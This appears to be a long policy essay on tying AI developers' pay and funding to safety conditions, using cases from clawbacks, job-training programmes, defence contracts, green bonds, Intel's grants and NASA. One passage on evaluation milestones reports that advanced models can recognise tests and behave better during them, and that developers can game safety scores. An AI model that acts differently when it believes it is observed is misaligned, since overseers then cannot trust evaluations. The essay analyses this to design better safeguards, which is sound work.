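Companies have taken back far more for misconduct that did not affect their accounts. McDonald's recovered $105 million from its former chief executive Steve Easterbrook over allegations that he had lied about relationships with employees, and BP took back more than $40 million from Bernard Looney for misleading its board, according to Intelligize's *Companies Going Above and Beyond Clawback Requirements*. Either sum exceeds everything in Ervine's survey. The companies acted under their own contracts and policies. Such terms often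 cover misconduct and damage to reputation as well as accounting errors, according to Mondaq's *Clawback Enforcement Under SEC Rule 10D-1*.

The Wells Fargo case is closest to a safety failure, because executives had allowed a harmful practice to continue. Staff under pressure to meet sales targets opened perhaps two million accounts that customers had not asked for. The fees were tiny next to the bank's profits, and the bank did not restate its accounts. After regulators fined the bank $185 million in September 2016, the board cancelled about $41 million of unvested shares held by the chief executive, John Stumpf, and $19 million held by Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the retail bank. In April 2017, after an internal investigation, the board recovered another $28 million from Stumpf and cancelled about $47 million of Tolstedt's share options.

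The $28 million from Stumpf was the only part of that $135 million that had already been paid out. The board took the rest by cancelling awards that the bank still controlled. A safety condition on pay would probably work the same way, so the amount of deferred pay matters more than how broadly the contract defines the right to recover money already paid. The board acted almost three years after Los Angeles journalists had reported on the sales pressure, so a shorter deferral period would have left it with less to cancel.

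### Bonuses for safety

A company can pay executives a bonus for good safety results instead of taking money away after a failure. Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, based a quarter of its executives' annual bonuses on safety. In April 2010 the rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and causing the largest marine oil spill in US history. Transocean told shareholders the following year that 2010 had been its best year for safety, and it paid its executives about two-thirds of the maximum safety bonus.

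The company had followed its formula, which was based on how often employees had accidents and how severe those accidents could have been. Drilling crews have many minor injuries and very few explosions, so a fall in minor injuries could outweigh a disaster in the average. After a public outcry, the executives gave their safety bonuses, about $250,000 in total, to a fund for the victims' families. A safety bonus at an AI developer could fail in the same way if it depended on how many harmful answers users reported, since a model might give fewer of them while becoming better at helping someone build a weapon. The contract would need a separate term that cancelled the whole bonus after a serious failure.

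After a panel blew out of a 737 Max in flight in January 2024, Boeing made safety and quality worth 60% of the annual bonus in its commercial aircraft division. Financial results had previously determined 75% of the annual bonus. But an annual bonus is usually a small part of a senior executive's pay, and long-term share awards still rise in value when the company delivers more aircraft.

Microsoft is a closer comparison, because it sells AI and changed its executive pay after a security failure. In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into the email accounts of senior US officials through Microsoft's systems, and a federal review board concluded that the company could have prevented it. From July 2024 Microsoft based a third of the individual-performance part of each senior executive's bonus on cybersecurity. The pay committee of Microsoft's board judges the results, so it can take account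 of a serious incident that a formula might miss, but outsiders can't easily tell how strict it has been.

Satya Nadella, the chief executive, also asked the board to reduce his cash bonus for the year to June 2024 because of the security failures. He received $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million. His total pay still rose by 63% that year to $79.1 million, mostly in shares. The increase in the value of his share awards was several times larger than the $5.5 million cut to his bonus.

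### Pay at AI developers

Anthropic applied to list its shares on Nasdaq, so it needs a clawback policy that complies with Rule 10D-1. There may be little pay to recover under that policy. The rule covers pay that depends on financial results or the share price, but not awards that depend only on staying in the job (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *SEC Clawback Rules*, 2025).

The awards to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, its president, appear to be of this kind. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, reports that in February 2026 each received about 1.4 million share options and 2.4 million restricted stock units, which are promises of shares at a later date. Each received another 537,000 units in July. The units turn into shares in quarterly instalments over several years, starting once the company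 is public, as long as the recipient still works there. If Anthropic had to restate its profits, the restatement would not change the size of these awards, so the company would have nothing to recover under the rule.

The founders' existing shares are even further outside the rule, which applies to incentive pay that an executive receives while the company is listed. The founders got most of their shares years earlier. Each of the seven holds between 231 million and 244 million shares, a stake that Gerut values at $21 billion to $30 billion depending on the company's worth. Press accounts disagree about Dario Amodei's pay for 2025. *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites an early prospectus seen by Reuters, while Gerut's figures from the published filing are lower. On either account, his pay for the year was less than a thousandth of the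 value of his stake.

Another reason the rule does not cover five of the founders is that Anthropic counts only the Amodeis among its founders as executive officers. Some of the five hold titles such as chief compute officer and chief science officer, and may have as much influence over whether a model is ready for release as the finance chief, whom the rule covers. If the SEC's proposed reform goes ahead, Anthropic will no longer have to publish Daniela Amodei's pay, because she is neither chief executive nor chief financial officer.

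A contract could go further than the rule and cancel unvested awards after a safety breach. Gerut estimates that if the company were worth $2 trillion, the Amodeis' 2026 awards would be worth about $505 million each and a founder's stake up to $30 billion. Suppose, for illustration, that an early release would raise the company's value by 2%. A founder with $30 billion of shares would gain $600 million. If there is a 30% chance, as in the earlier example, that someone establishes the breach and enforces the condition, the founder's expected loss from forfeiting the whole $505 million is only about $150 million. For the expected loss to outweigh the gain, the founder would need to have more than $2 billion at risk, or roughly 7% of the stake.

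So a founder's safety clawback would have to include shares that the founder already owns. Founders can legally agree to this, and OpenAI's threat to cancel former employees' vested equity shows that a developer has already written such terms into contracts. The founders could place some of their shares in escrow and forfeit them after a breach. It matters who would receive the forfeited shares, because each founder has pledged to give 80% of their stock to philanthropy, and sending the shares to a charity the founder already supports would hardly be a penalty. The pledge isn't legally binding, and it reduces what founders personally gain from a higher share price about as much as it reduces what they personally lose by forfeiting shares.

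Someone would also have to enforce the term. The proxy adviser ISS, which recommends how investors should vote, is stricter than the SEC and expects clawbacks to cover awards that depend only on time. Its recommendations have limited force at Anthropic, where a company jointly owned by the founders holds just over half of the ordinary votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes Anthropic as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which allows it to do without a fully independent pay committee. The directors chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, who are to form a majority of the board, would be better placed to decide whether a founder had breached a safety condition.

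SpaceX, which bought the developer xAI before going public in June 2026, gave Elon Musk 1.3 billion restricted shares. According to Gerut, the awards depend on the company's market value and on either a human colony on Mars or data centres in space, and could be worth $650 billion to $700 billion. Rule 10D-1 treats a share-price target as a financial measure, so it covers these awards but not the Amodeis'. But the rule would require a clawback only after a restatement. The market-value target also rewards Musk for any release that investors like, whether or not xAI has finished its safety tests.

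Mark Zuckerberg takes a salary of $1 from Meta and no share awards, so a pay clawback could recover almost nothing from him. At Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, a large part of Sundar Pichai's share awards has depended on how Alphabet's returns compare with those of other large companies. Microsoft's security measure is the closest that any of these companies has to a safety condition on a leader's pay, but it applies to cybersecurity. A Microsoft executive could earn that part of the bonus in full in a year when the company released an AI model that helped people make weapons.

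## What happens to a safety measure once money depends on it?

Transocean could pay safety bonuses for the year of the Deepwater Horizon explosion because its formula mostly counted smaller accidents. A measure can also fail less visibly, when people work harder at what it counts and neglect everything else. Economists call this the multitask problem.

### Paying for one task when there are two

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a debate about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to spend less time on creative thinking and writing because the exams tested only basic skills. The paper shows that the opponents can be right even if the scores are accurate and teachers respond strongly to money.

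In a simple version of the model, a worker's pay is β + αx, where β is a fixed wage, x is the measured result and α is the bonus per unit of x. How burdensome the work is depends on the worker's total effort, so spending time on one task makes it harder to spare time for another. A larger α therefore shifts effort towards the measured task. If the other task matters enough and nobody can measure it, the best α can be zero, leaving only the fixed wage.

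Suppose a developer has 100 safety researchers. Half run agreed tests, and the other half look for dangers that no test covers yet. Assume that n researchers on either task prevent √n units of harm, so each extra person adds less than the one before. This split prevents about 14.1 units. If a funder then pays for each completed test and the developer moves 40 people onto testing, the total falls to about 12.6. The funder sees 80% more tests, but the developer prevents about a tenth less harm. If the developer instead hires 40 more people to run tests, the total rises to about 16.6.

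So the danger depends on whether the two tasks compete for the same people. In AI safety they probably do, at least for a year or two, because experienced researchers are scarce. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the measurable tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the other tasks to someone whose pay is closer to fixed. A funder could pay an outside firm for each test and support exploratory research with a fixed grant, though the developer might respond to the grant by cutting its own research budget.

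Their other remedy is to reduce the reward for tasks that compete with the neglected one. For example, Google's revenue targets for Anthropic reward early releases. Dropping such a target would lower B, the gain from breaking a safety promise, without anyone having to measure safety.

A fixed wage works only if the worker will do a reasonable job without a bonus. An unconditional grant may therefore do more good than one tied to a badly measured condition if the developer's managers already care about safety, but it may achieve very little if they don't.

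### Dressing up results for the next tranche

Under staged funding, an investor can abandon a project after seeing early results, so the founder has a reason to make those results look better than they are. Economists call this window dressing. Cornelli and Yosha (2003), in *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities*, argue that the right kind of security, such as a loan that the investor may exchange for shares, can reduce the temptation.

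Suppose an investor lends $5 million, with the right to take half the shares instead of repayment, and the company turns out to be worth $30 million. The founder keeps $25 million if the investor takes repayment, but only $15 million if the investor converts. An earlier version of the paper, *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Debt*, explains that window dressing, or inflating results, makes the investor less likely to abandon the project but more likely to convert, which reduces the founder's profit.

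A safety contract could borrow the idea by making a developer put money at risk when it reports good results. For instance, a developer that reported very little fraud involving its model might have to deposit $100 million and forfeit $1 million for each serious case that an outsider traced to the model. It would lose $5 million for five cases and $80 million for eighty, so an optimistic report would be cheap only if it was accurate. This could work for harms that happen often enough to count, but not for a catastrophe that has never happened.

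*Manipulation and Fraud with Staged Financing* (2015) models two rounds of short-term funding and finds that the expected total amount of manipulation can be higher or lower than under long-term funding. It also finds that anti-fraud measures are more effective in the first round, so a funder with a limited budget for auditors might spend most of it early.

### What job-training agencies did

Public services offer better evidence than start-ups, because researchers can compare the official results with what happened to the people involved. Under the US Job Training Partnership Act, more than 600 local centres trained people who had trouble finding work. The main measure of a centre's performance was the share of trainees who had a job when they left the programme, and centres that met the standard could earn awards. But a centre could wait up to 90 days after training ended before reporting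 whether someone had a job.

*An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (Courty and Marschke, 2004) found that centres used those 90 days to choose the date that made their results look best. They tended to report people with jobs promptly and delay reporting unemployed people in case they found work. This raised the reported employment rate from 47.0% to 58.3%.

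Centres could also gain at the end of the year by choosing when to report unemployed trainees. Suppose the standard was 60% and a centre had reported on 100 people, 66 of them with jobs. It could report ten more who were unemployed and still meet the standard exactly, with 66 out of 110. A centre that had no hope of meeting the standard could report all its remaining unemployed trainees at once, so that they would not count against it the following year. Courty and Marschke found that centres doing either very well or very badly did report their unemployed trainees sooner.

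Some of this was only bookkeeping, but it also made the training less effective. Training raised earnings less at the centres that manipulated their dates more, and less for people who trained in June, the last month of the programme year, when centres were more likely to cut training short. The researchers think staff were diverting time from training to the year-end figures.

The measure itself was poor, so accurate reporting would not have solved the problem. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith found that short-term employment results did not predict the long-term effect of training, and in some cases were negatively related to it. A model's safety score at release could be just as poor a predictor of the harm it does over the next two years.

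Centres also had a reason to enrol people who would have found work anyway. Heckman and Smith found suggestive evidence of this at centres that specialised in on-the-job training, which could delay enrolling someone until an employer had agreed to take them. But Heckman and colleagues found little evidence that selecting these people made the programme less efficient.

### Easier clients in Britain's Work Programme

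The British government tried to prevent this kind of selection when it launched the Work Programme in 2011. The programme paid contractors mainly for getting long-term unemployed people into lasting jobs. *Creaming and Parking in Quasi-Marketised Welfare-to-Work Schemes* (Carter and Whitworth, 2015) describes how contractors might respond by concentrating on the clients who are easiest to place ("creaming") and neglecting those who are hardest to place ("parking").

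The government divided clients into nine groups, mostly by the benefit they claimed, and paid more for the harder groups. But clients within a group still varied widely. Suppose a contractor earned £4,000 for each client in a group who found a job. Spending £500 on someone with a 50% chance of finding work would yield an expected profit of £1,500, while spending £3,000 on someone with a 10% chance would yield an expected loss of £2,600. The official evaluation concluded that creaming and parking were happening despite the payment groups. One provider described seeing the most employable clients once or twice a week and perhaps telephoning the least employable once a month.

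The National Audit Office's *The Work Programme* (2014) found that contractors planned to spend 54% less on each harder-to-help client than they had proposed when bidding. Among people on the main sickness benefit who had completed the programme, 11% had found lasting work, compared with 12% under earlier programmes and the 22% the government had expected. Results for easier groups were also close to those of earlier programmes. The Work Programme as a whole cost about 2% less than those programmes would have for similar results. So the payments probably changed who got help but had little effect on how many people found work.

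The programme's bonuses for high performance had a simpler flaw. The measure was so sensitive to changes in the number of new clients that all 40 contracts were likely to qualify, at a cost of £31 million. With an accurate measure, the bonuses would have cost about £6 million. A safety measure could have the same problem. If a developer counts harmful answers as a share of all answers, the rate roughly halves when the number of harmless questions doubles, even though the model is no safer.

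### When incentives improve results

Payment by results can also achieve some of its aims. In a later book chapter, Courty and Marschke review studies of schools and job centres. In Chicago, maths and reading scores rose sharply after the school system began holding schools accountable for them in 1996–97. Teachers also placed more children in special education, made more children repeat a year and neglected science and social studies. At Jobcentre Plus, the British public employment agency, team bonuses increased the number of people placed in jobs but had little effect on the quality of the work, which was measured less precisely.

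Koning and Heinrich (2013) compared job-placement contracts as they moved from partial to full payment by results. Full payment appears to have increased placements among the more employable clients, but their jobs did not last longer. Providers selected clients and manipulated the system in other ways, but this had little effect on the programme's outcomes, so manipulation doesn't necessarily cancel the benefit of an incentive. If developers are neglecting tests that everyone agrees are useful, paying for those tests could be worthwhile even if some of the money is wasted.

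A funder can also check whether a measure is losing its value. Courty and Marschke's *A General Test of Gaming* compares how closely a measure matches an organisation's true goal before and after money depends on it. The two researchers found evidence that the match weakened in a public sector organisation, which is a sign of gaming. Before offering any money, an AI funder could record how well test scores predict problems in real use, then repeat the comparison a year later.

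### Letting officials judge

A funder that distrusts formulas could ask people to judge the work as a whole. The US Department of Defense does this with award fees, which officials typically decide every six months after grading a contractor on qualities such as management and technical skill. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, sampled 93 contracts from a group of 597 that used award fees or formula-based incentive fees. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005) estimates that the median award-fee contract had paid 90% of the money available. Contractors had received about $8 billion in award fees, and these payments had little to do with whether their programmes had met their goals.

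The development cost of the F/A-22 fighter had risen by 47%, but its main contractor had received 91% of the available fee, or $849 million. The cost of a missile-warning satellite system had almost doubled, and its contractor had received 74%. Officials on about half of the award-fee contracts also gave contractors another chance to earn an estimated $669 million in fees they had missed.

The criteria were part of the problem. On one Navy shipbuilding contract, half the award fee, or $28 million, depended on management, including how well the contractor responded to officials and whether it delivered data on time. A contractor could score well on these while the ship went over budget. Officials nevertheless believed fees had improved performance on 77% of the contracts, though the department had never collected the data to test this.

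Linking a fee to a result stopped some of the waste but did not guarantee the result. The contractor for the Airborne Laser, an aircraft meant to shoot down missiles, had received 95% of its available fee despite delays and rising costs. In 2002 the Missile Defense Agency made the next $73.6 million depend on a successful demonstration by the end of 2004. The contractor missed the deadline and received none of that money.

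Formula-based fees also had a mixed record. Contractors exceeded the target price, or expected to, on 52% of the 27 sampled contracts that used only incentive fees, but the formula usually reduced their fees in those cases.

GAO's *Federal Contracting* (2009) estimates that later rules limiting contractors' second chances to earn fees would save the Department of Defense more than $450 million across eight programmes by October 2010. But some programmes still let contractors try again, and others paid up to 84% of the fee for merely satisfactory work.

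### Weak targets and small penalties

Sustainability-linked bonds show that a condition can be hard to evade but too weak to matter. These bonds typically pay investors a higher interest rate if the borrower misses an environmental target. The Italian energy company Enel, the largest corporate issuer, missed its 2023 target for emissions from power generation. The interest rate on the affected bonds then rose by 0.25 percentage points, according to Energy Connects' *Enel Forced to Raise Coupons on $11 Billion of ESG Bonds*. IPE reports that the increase applied to ten bonds and took effect after Enel published figures confirming the miss.

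The penalty was small for a company of Enel's size. Euromoney's *An issuer missing its targets means that SLBs work* estimated it in advance at about $27 million a year, and S&P Global (2023) reports that Enel itself had expected to pay about €80 million over the bonds' lifetime. The same miss raised the rate on Enel's €13.5 billion credit facility by only 5 basis points (BNN Bloomberg, 2024), which comes to at most €6.75 million a year.

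In the incentive condition, q and r were both high, because Enel had to publish its emissions and the contract required the higher rate. The weakness was that L was small. An AI developer with $10 billion of such bonds would pay an extra $25 million a year after a breach, compared with a gain of $4 billion in the earlier worked example.

Borrowers can also weaken the penalty by having it start later. On a seven-year, $1 billion bond, a 25-basis-point rate increase costs $10 million if it starts after three years but only $2.5 million if it starts after six. Ul Haq and Doumbia (2022), in *Structural Loopholes in Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, found that bonds with these penalties were more likely to have late target dates, and that larger penalties tended to come with later dates. The bonds were also more likely to allow early repayment, which could let the borrower avoid the penalty. High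 emitters were the most likely to use such terms. An AI contract would have the same weakness if it tested compliance after the developer had replaced the model.

Targets can also be too easy. The Climate Bonds Initiative, a non-profit that studies green debt, found that more than 80% of 768 bonds were not aligned with global climate goals, allAfrica reports. The initiative's *Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (2024) attributes this to poor design and weak company plans rather than to the basic idea. Tesco, the British supermarket chain, met the emissions condition on €750 million of notes, according to its *Satisfaction of 2029 ESG Note GHG KPI Condition*. In July 2026 it announced a 68% emissions reduction for the year the notes specified, against a required 60%, so its interest rate stayed the same. Investors can't tell from the announcement whether Tesco worked hard or the target was easy.

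Investors in sustainability-linked bonds earn more when the issuer misses its target, so they don't necessarily want a harder target that the issuer will meet. García Villarejo (2026), in *Los bonos sostenibles premian ahora a quien anticipa incumplimientos*, reports that the bank Barclays sees an opportunity in bonds whose issuers miss their targets. The European Commission must report by 21 December 2026 on whether to regulate the market, according to the Florence School of Banking and Finance's *Is it time to regulate sustainability-linked bonds?* (2026).

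### Comparing possible AI safety milestones

A funder could tie a tranche to a test result, a budget, an audit, a certificate, a reporting duty or a delay. The ratings in the table are rough judgements that assume the developer wants the money and wants to spend as little as possible to earn it.

| Milestone | Verifiability | Ease of manipulation | Closeness to actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a safety evaluation | High if outsiders run it, otherwise low | High | Medium for common misuse, low for rare failures |
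| Share of spending or compute | Medium, with access to internal records | High | Low |
| Completed audit | High | Medium, or high if the developer picks the auditor | Low to medium, depending on access |
| Security certification | High | Medium | Medium for theft of a model, low for other dangers |
| Incident reporting | High for filed reports, low for missing ones | High if money depends on the number | High, but only after something has gone wrong |
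| Delay before release | High for public release, low for internal use | Medium | Low unless the developer uses the time well |

Evaluation scores are attractive because they measure the model itself, but a developer can raise them in many ways. It can train the model on similar questions, or run a test repeatedly and publish only the best result. In 2025 researchers found that some large developers had privately tried many versions of their models on a popular public leaderboard and published only selected scores. When a test looks for a dangerous ability, a low score is the passing result, so a developer could pass by making little effort to draw the ability out.

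The model may also behave differently during the test. Developers and outside researchers reported in 2025 and 2026 that advanced models can often recognise a test, and that some behave better when they do. Suppose a model refuses 990 of 1,000 dangerous requests in a test but only 900 of 1,000 in ordinary use. The developer has reported its score honestly, but dangerous requests succeed ten times as often in ordinary use as in the test. More realistic tests and samples of real use would help, but perhaps less as models get better at telling tests from real use.

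A developer can meet a target for the share of spending or compute that goes to safety by relabelling other work, such as making a product more reliable, as safety research. OpenAI's 20% pledge had the same problem. Even a truthful figure is weak evidence of how good the research was.

Compliance is easy to verify if the contract requires only that an audit be completed. But a developer that chooses its own auditor can choose a lenient one, or limit the audit to systems it knows are in good order. Security certificates have a similar weakness when the company decides which systems they cover. Ordinary commercial standards may also be designed for weaker attackers than the governments that might try to steal a frontier model. And a perfectly secure model can still give dangerous help to its users.

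A developer that earns more for reporting few incidents has a reason to look less hard for them and to classify serious ones as minor. A funder could instead pay for prompt reporting, regardless of the number of incidents, and take money away only when someone else discovers one that the developer concealed. The developer would then have less reason to hide incidents, though outsiders might never find out about those that happen inside the company.

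Everyone can see when a product goes on sale, but to measure a delay, the funder also needs to know when the developer would otherwise have released it. A company planning a March release could announce one for January, wait until March and collect two months' payment for doing nothing different. This would be harder if the delay were counted from an event the developer can't easily move, such as giving outside testers the finished model. A delay reduces risk only if someone uses the time to find and fix problems.

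### Are process milestones safer?

Most of these milestones pay for a step in the process rather than a safe result. Supporters argue that a developer can control whether it completes an audit or files a report, so payment doesn't depend on luck, and that a court can check these steps more easily than it can assess a model. Critics usually object that such milestones reward paperwork.

Process conditions can be hard to check. Contractors in the Work Programme proposed 212 minimum service standards between them, and the government could not monitor them effectively. Evidence also supports the paperwork objection. GAO describes a US call-centre contract that based part of its award fee on having enough staff on duty, which doesn't show whether callers got useful answers.

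But for severe risks, a funder has to pay for some kind of process, because paying only if no disaster happens barely deters carelessness. The main concern is then how much a developer would save by doing the process badly.

Suppose a thorough audit costs $20 million and a superficial one costs $1 million, and either would release the tranche. A developer that picks and pays the auditor saves $19 million by choosing the superficial audit. If the funder picks the auditor, and the contract fixes the fee and guarantees six weeks of access to the model, the developer can no longer save money this way. The developer could still be uncooperative, but the auditor could report this before the funder paid.

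The funder could also let the auditor choose the tests after the developer has finished the model, so the developer can't train for them. And it could pay the developer for giving the auditor access, regardless of the results, which removes one reason to distort them. However, a developer could then allow a thorough audit, receive a terrible report, collect its money and release the model anyway.

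To prevent that, the funder would have to make part of the money depend on what the developer does after a bad result. For example, $1 billion of a $10 billion grant could pay for access, and the other $9 billion could depend on the developer holding back the model until the auditor confirms that it has fixed any serious problem. The larger payment would bring back the developer's incentive to manipulate the tests, but the developer would no longer run them.

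## Will the funder enforce the condition when it is missed?

Suppose the auditor finds a serious problem, the developer releases the model anyway, and the funder has the right to keep the other $9 billion. The worked examples mostly set r, the chance that the funder uses that right, at 0.5. The real value of r depends on what the funder would lose by enforcing the condition, which may be a lot if it has already invested.

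### Why a rational funder may pay anyway

A funder that owns part of a developer can lose money by enforcing a safety condition. Suppose a hypothetical funder owns 11% of a developer and has promised it another $10 billion, and the developer misses a condition. If the funder withholds the money, the developer has to cancel chip orders and its market value falls by $20 billion, so the funder's shares lose $2.2 billion. The funder may also have profited from the breach. If an early release added $4 billion to the developer's value, the funder's shares gained $440 million.

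A funder that owns a fraction s of a developer loses s × D by enforcing the condition, where D is the resulting fall in the developer's value. It will enforce only if it gains more than that by doing so, perhaps because other companies will then take its conditions seriously. If that gain is worth $1 billion, a funder with an 11% stake will enforce only when D is below about $9.1 billion, while one with a 1% stake will enforce when D is anything below $100 billion. Larger shareholders can therefore make bigger threats but have less reason to carry them out.

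A developer that foresees this will take the threat less seriously. In the earlier example, lowering r from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts the expected loss from $3 billion to $0.6 billion, and the funder would need to have about $67 billion at stake to deter the breach.

Economists call this a soft budget constraint. János Kornai used the term for socialist economies, where state firms expected the government to cover their losses. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, showed that it can arise without political pressure. In their model, a bank cannot tell at first whether a project is good or bad. A good project finishes after one stage, while a bad one needs a second stage.

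Suppose a bank funds projects in two stages that cost $10 billion each, and a bad project returns $14 billion once finished. The bank loses $6 billion on a bad project, so it wouldn't have funded the first stage had it known. But once it has spent the first $10 billion, stopping means losing all of it, while paying for the second stage cuts the loss to $6 billion. A manager who benefits personally from finishing the project can predict this, and so applies for money even when the project is bad. A promise not to refinance doesn't help, because by then both sides would rather drop it.

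Dividing the money between two banks can make the threat credible. If the first bank has nothing left, a second has to pay for the next stage and takes part of the return. The first bank then gains less from supervising the project, so it supervises less and the finished project is worth less, say $9 billion. Nobody will spend $10 billion to get that, so managers with bad projects don't apply. Dewatripont and Maskin add that two creditors may find it harder to agree on a rescue.

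Their model suggests that a government could be an especially weak enforcer, because a funder that counts benefits to society as well as its own return will refinance more readily. A government that values a developer's jobs, or its lead over foreign rivals, would have more reasons to keep paying. In the model, however, funders that can credibly stop paying may also discourage valuable projects that take a long time.

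The problem is in one respect worse for AI safety, because the bank in the model keeps funding a project it regrets, while a developer that breaks a safety condition may be an excellent investment.

### Bank loans

Business loans contain many conditions, and lenders and borrowers often change the terms. *Renegotiation of financial contracts* (Roberts and Sufi, 2009) followed 1,000 loans made to listed US companies between 1996 and 2005. The parties changed the amount, interest rate or maturity of 75% of the loans before they fell due, and of more than 90% of those lasting over a year. On average, the first change came about 18 months into the loan. Changes to the amount averaged $193 million, compared with an average loan of $450 million. *The Role of Dynamic Renegotiation and Asymmetric Information in Financial Contracting* (Roberts) found that the typical bank loan is renegotiated five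 times, or once every nine months.

These figures do not show how often lenders forgive a breach. Fewer than 18% of the renegotiations were connected with a missed payment or a broken covenant (a loan condition such as a limit on debt). More often, new information had changed what each side could demand. A borrower whose finances had improved, or who could borrow more cheaply elsewhere, could ask for a larger loan or a lower rate. Roberts and Sufi also left out waivers that changed none of the three main terms, so lenders may have forgiven many breaches that the study did not count.

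Lenders often seem to demand compensation for a breach. The borrower had violated a covenant in the year before 21% of the renegotiations that worsened its terms, compared with 5% of those that improved them. A bank can reasonably accept a higher interest rate in return for more risk, because it bears that risk. But if an investor let a developer skip its safety tests in return for cheaper shares, the investor would collect the compensation while the public bore much of the risk.

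### Foreign aid

Aid donors have tried to get governments to make reforms, such as cutting budget deficits, by making loans and grants conditional on them. Villanger (2003) cites five studies published between 1989 and 2000 as evidence that this fails. In the best-known example, the World Bank paid Kenya's government for the same agricultural reform four times in about 15 years, and the government reversed it each time after receiving the money.

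Svensson (2003), in *Why conditional aid does not work and what can be done about it*, traces the failure to enforce aid conditions to the donor's incentives. A donor usually commits money to a particular country before any reform has happened. If the reform fails, withholding the money hurts people the donor wanted to help and leaves the donor's officials with an unspent budget. The recipient can predict that the donor will pay anyway. A company that expects to win contracts from the aid may also press the donor to release it. An AI developer's chip suppliers would have a similar reason to press its funder to keep paying.

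The people who suffer from a failed reform cannot punish the donor. *The institutional economics of foreign aid* (Svensson, 2006) explains that the taxpayers who finance aid live in different countries from the people it is meant to benefit, so the usual feedback from beneficiaries to funders does not work. The people whom a safety condition protects would be in a similar position, since most of them would not know the contract existed.

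### Intel's chip grants

A government can also give up its conditions in exchange for something else. In November 2024 the chipmaker Intel signed a grant agreement with the US Commerce Department under the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises chip factories. Intel would receive money as it met construction milestones. It would have to share some profits if the projects did very well, and the government could claw back grants already paid.

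By March 2025 Intel had received about $2.2 billion. A new administration had put the rest on hold while it renegotiated the deal, according to China Money Network's *Intel’s China Ties Drew Trump’s Scrutiny as CHIPS Funds Were Held* (2026).

Intel (2025) announced in August that the US government would take a 9.9% stake in the company for $8.9 billion. Of that, $5.7 billion was the unpaid part of the grants, and $3.2 billion came from Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military. The clawback and profit-sharing terms on the $2.2 billion already paid would end, "to create permanency of capital".

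According to Intel's filing of 27 August 2025, the amendment removed the project milestones, the profit-sharing, the workforce requirements that went beyond the law, and most other restrictions. Intel certified that it had already spent at least $7.865 billion on the projects, roughly the size of the whole grant, and received the remaining $5.695 billion at once. The government may still be able to demand repayment if Intel breaks the Act's limits on expanding in certain foreign countries, or spends the grants on dividends or share buybacks.

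The Intel case shows that conditions last only while the funder wants what they secure. The administration that wrote the milestones wanted factories, but the next one wanted shares. A safety condition attached to public money could disappear the same way after an election. The change does not mean that Intel had missed a milestone and the government had forgiven it. According to *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026), court documents show the Commerce Department pressing Intel to hand over the 9.9% stake, which hardly looks like leniency. Owning that stake also gives the government more to lose from punishing Intel, because a penalty that cut the company's value by $10 billion would cost the government almost $1 billion.

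### How NASA stopped paying Rocketplane Kistler

NASA, the US space agency, did enforce its conditions. In August 2006 it chose two companies to develop spacecraft to carry cargo to the International Space Station. It promised SpaceX $278 million and Rocketplane Kistler about $207 million, in instalments it would pay only after each company completed agreed milestones. Rocketplane had an impressive design for a reusable rocket but weak finances, and it needed to raise about $500 million from private investors.

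NASA had planned for that weakness. According to its official history of the programme, NASA put financial milestones early in the agreements as an "exit ramp" before it had spent much. It also limited its own right to end an agreement to cases where the company missed its milestones, both sides consented, or something outside NASA's control happened, such as Congress refusing the money.

NASA renegotiated Rocketplane's deadline for completing its financing, but the company missed the new one in May 2007. It also failed to complete a design review of its cargo module on time. *Time Runs out for RpK* (Berger, 2007) reports that NASA sent a formal notice of breach on 7 September, which gave the company 30 days to fix the problems. NASA ended the agreement on 18 October. The programme's manager, Alan Lindenmoyer, said NASA had spent the past year giving the company every opportunity to succeed.

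SpaceNews reports that Rocketplane had received $32.1 million of the promised $206.8 million. NASA opened a competition for the remaining money on 22 October and received 13 proposals within a month. Rocketplane appealed against the termination in less than a day, and later argued that NASA had used the wrong kind of contract for the new competition. GAO's *Rocketplane Kistler* (2008) rejected that argument in January. In February NASA gave Orbital Sciences an agreement worth about $170 million.

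#### What made the threat credible

NASA had little to lose by stopping. It had paid only about 16% of the agreed funding and owned no shares in Rocketplane. It could easily check whether the company had raised the money it needed. The company's failure to raise it also suggested that further public money would be wasted, so NASA had its own reasons to enforce the condition.

NASA also had other companies to turn to. SpaceX was still working on its own spacecraft, and earlier in 2007 NASA had signed agreements with five companies that had lost the original competition, giving them technical advice but no money. Lindenmoyer insisted on these agreements, which a NASA lawyer said would "keep those folks in the game". Four of the five entered the new competition, and two reached the final round. The winner, Orbital, was not among the five, but it already had enough money of its own to finish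 the work.

NASA's later treatment of SpaceX and Orbital suggests that these alternatives mattered. Both companies also fell behind schedule. GAO testified in 2011 that problems with SpaceX's rocket and spacecraft had delayed the company by almost two years. NASA did not end either agreement. It added new milestones, such as extra ground and flight tests, and the programme received about $300 million more. By then NASA was about to retire the Space Shuttle and increasingly depended on the two companies to supply the station.

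NASA therefore enforced the same kind of agreement strictly when it had replacements and leniently when it needed the recipients. Other factors could also explain the difference. SpaceX and Orbital were making technical progress while Rocketplane could not pay for its rocket, and extra tests were a sensible response to the delays. But a funder that relied on a single AI developer would probably find enforcement as difficult as NASA would have found it in 2011.

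### When a waiver is the right decision

NASA's leniency worked out well. SpaceX reached the station in May 2012, and both companies had completed their demonstrations by the end of 2013. If NASA had cancelled the agreements over missed dates, it would have lost two working spacecraft. NASA had also written the milestones in broad terms and settled the details of each review closer to its date, because it expected the designs to change.

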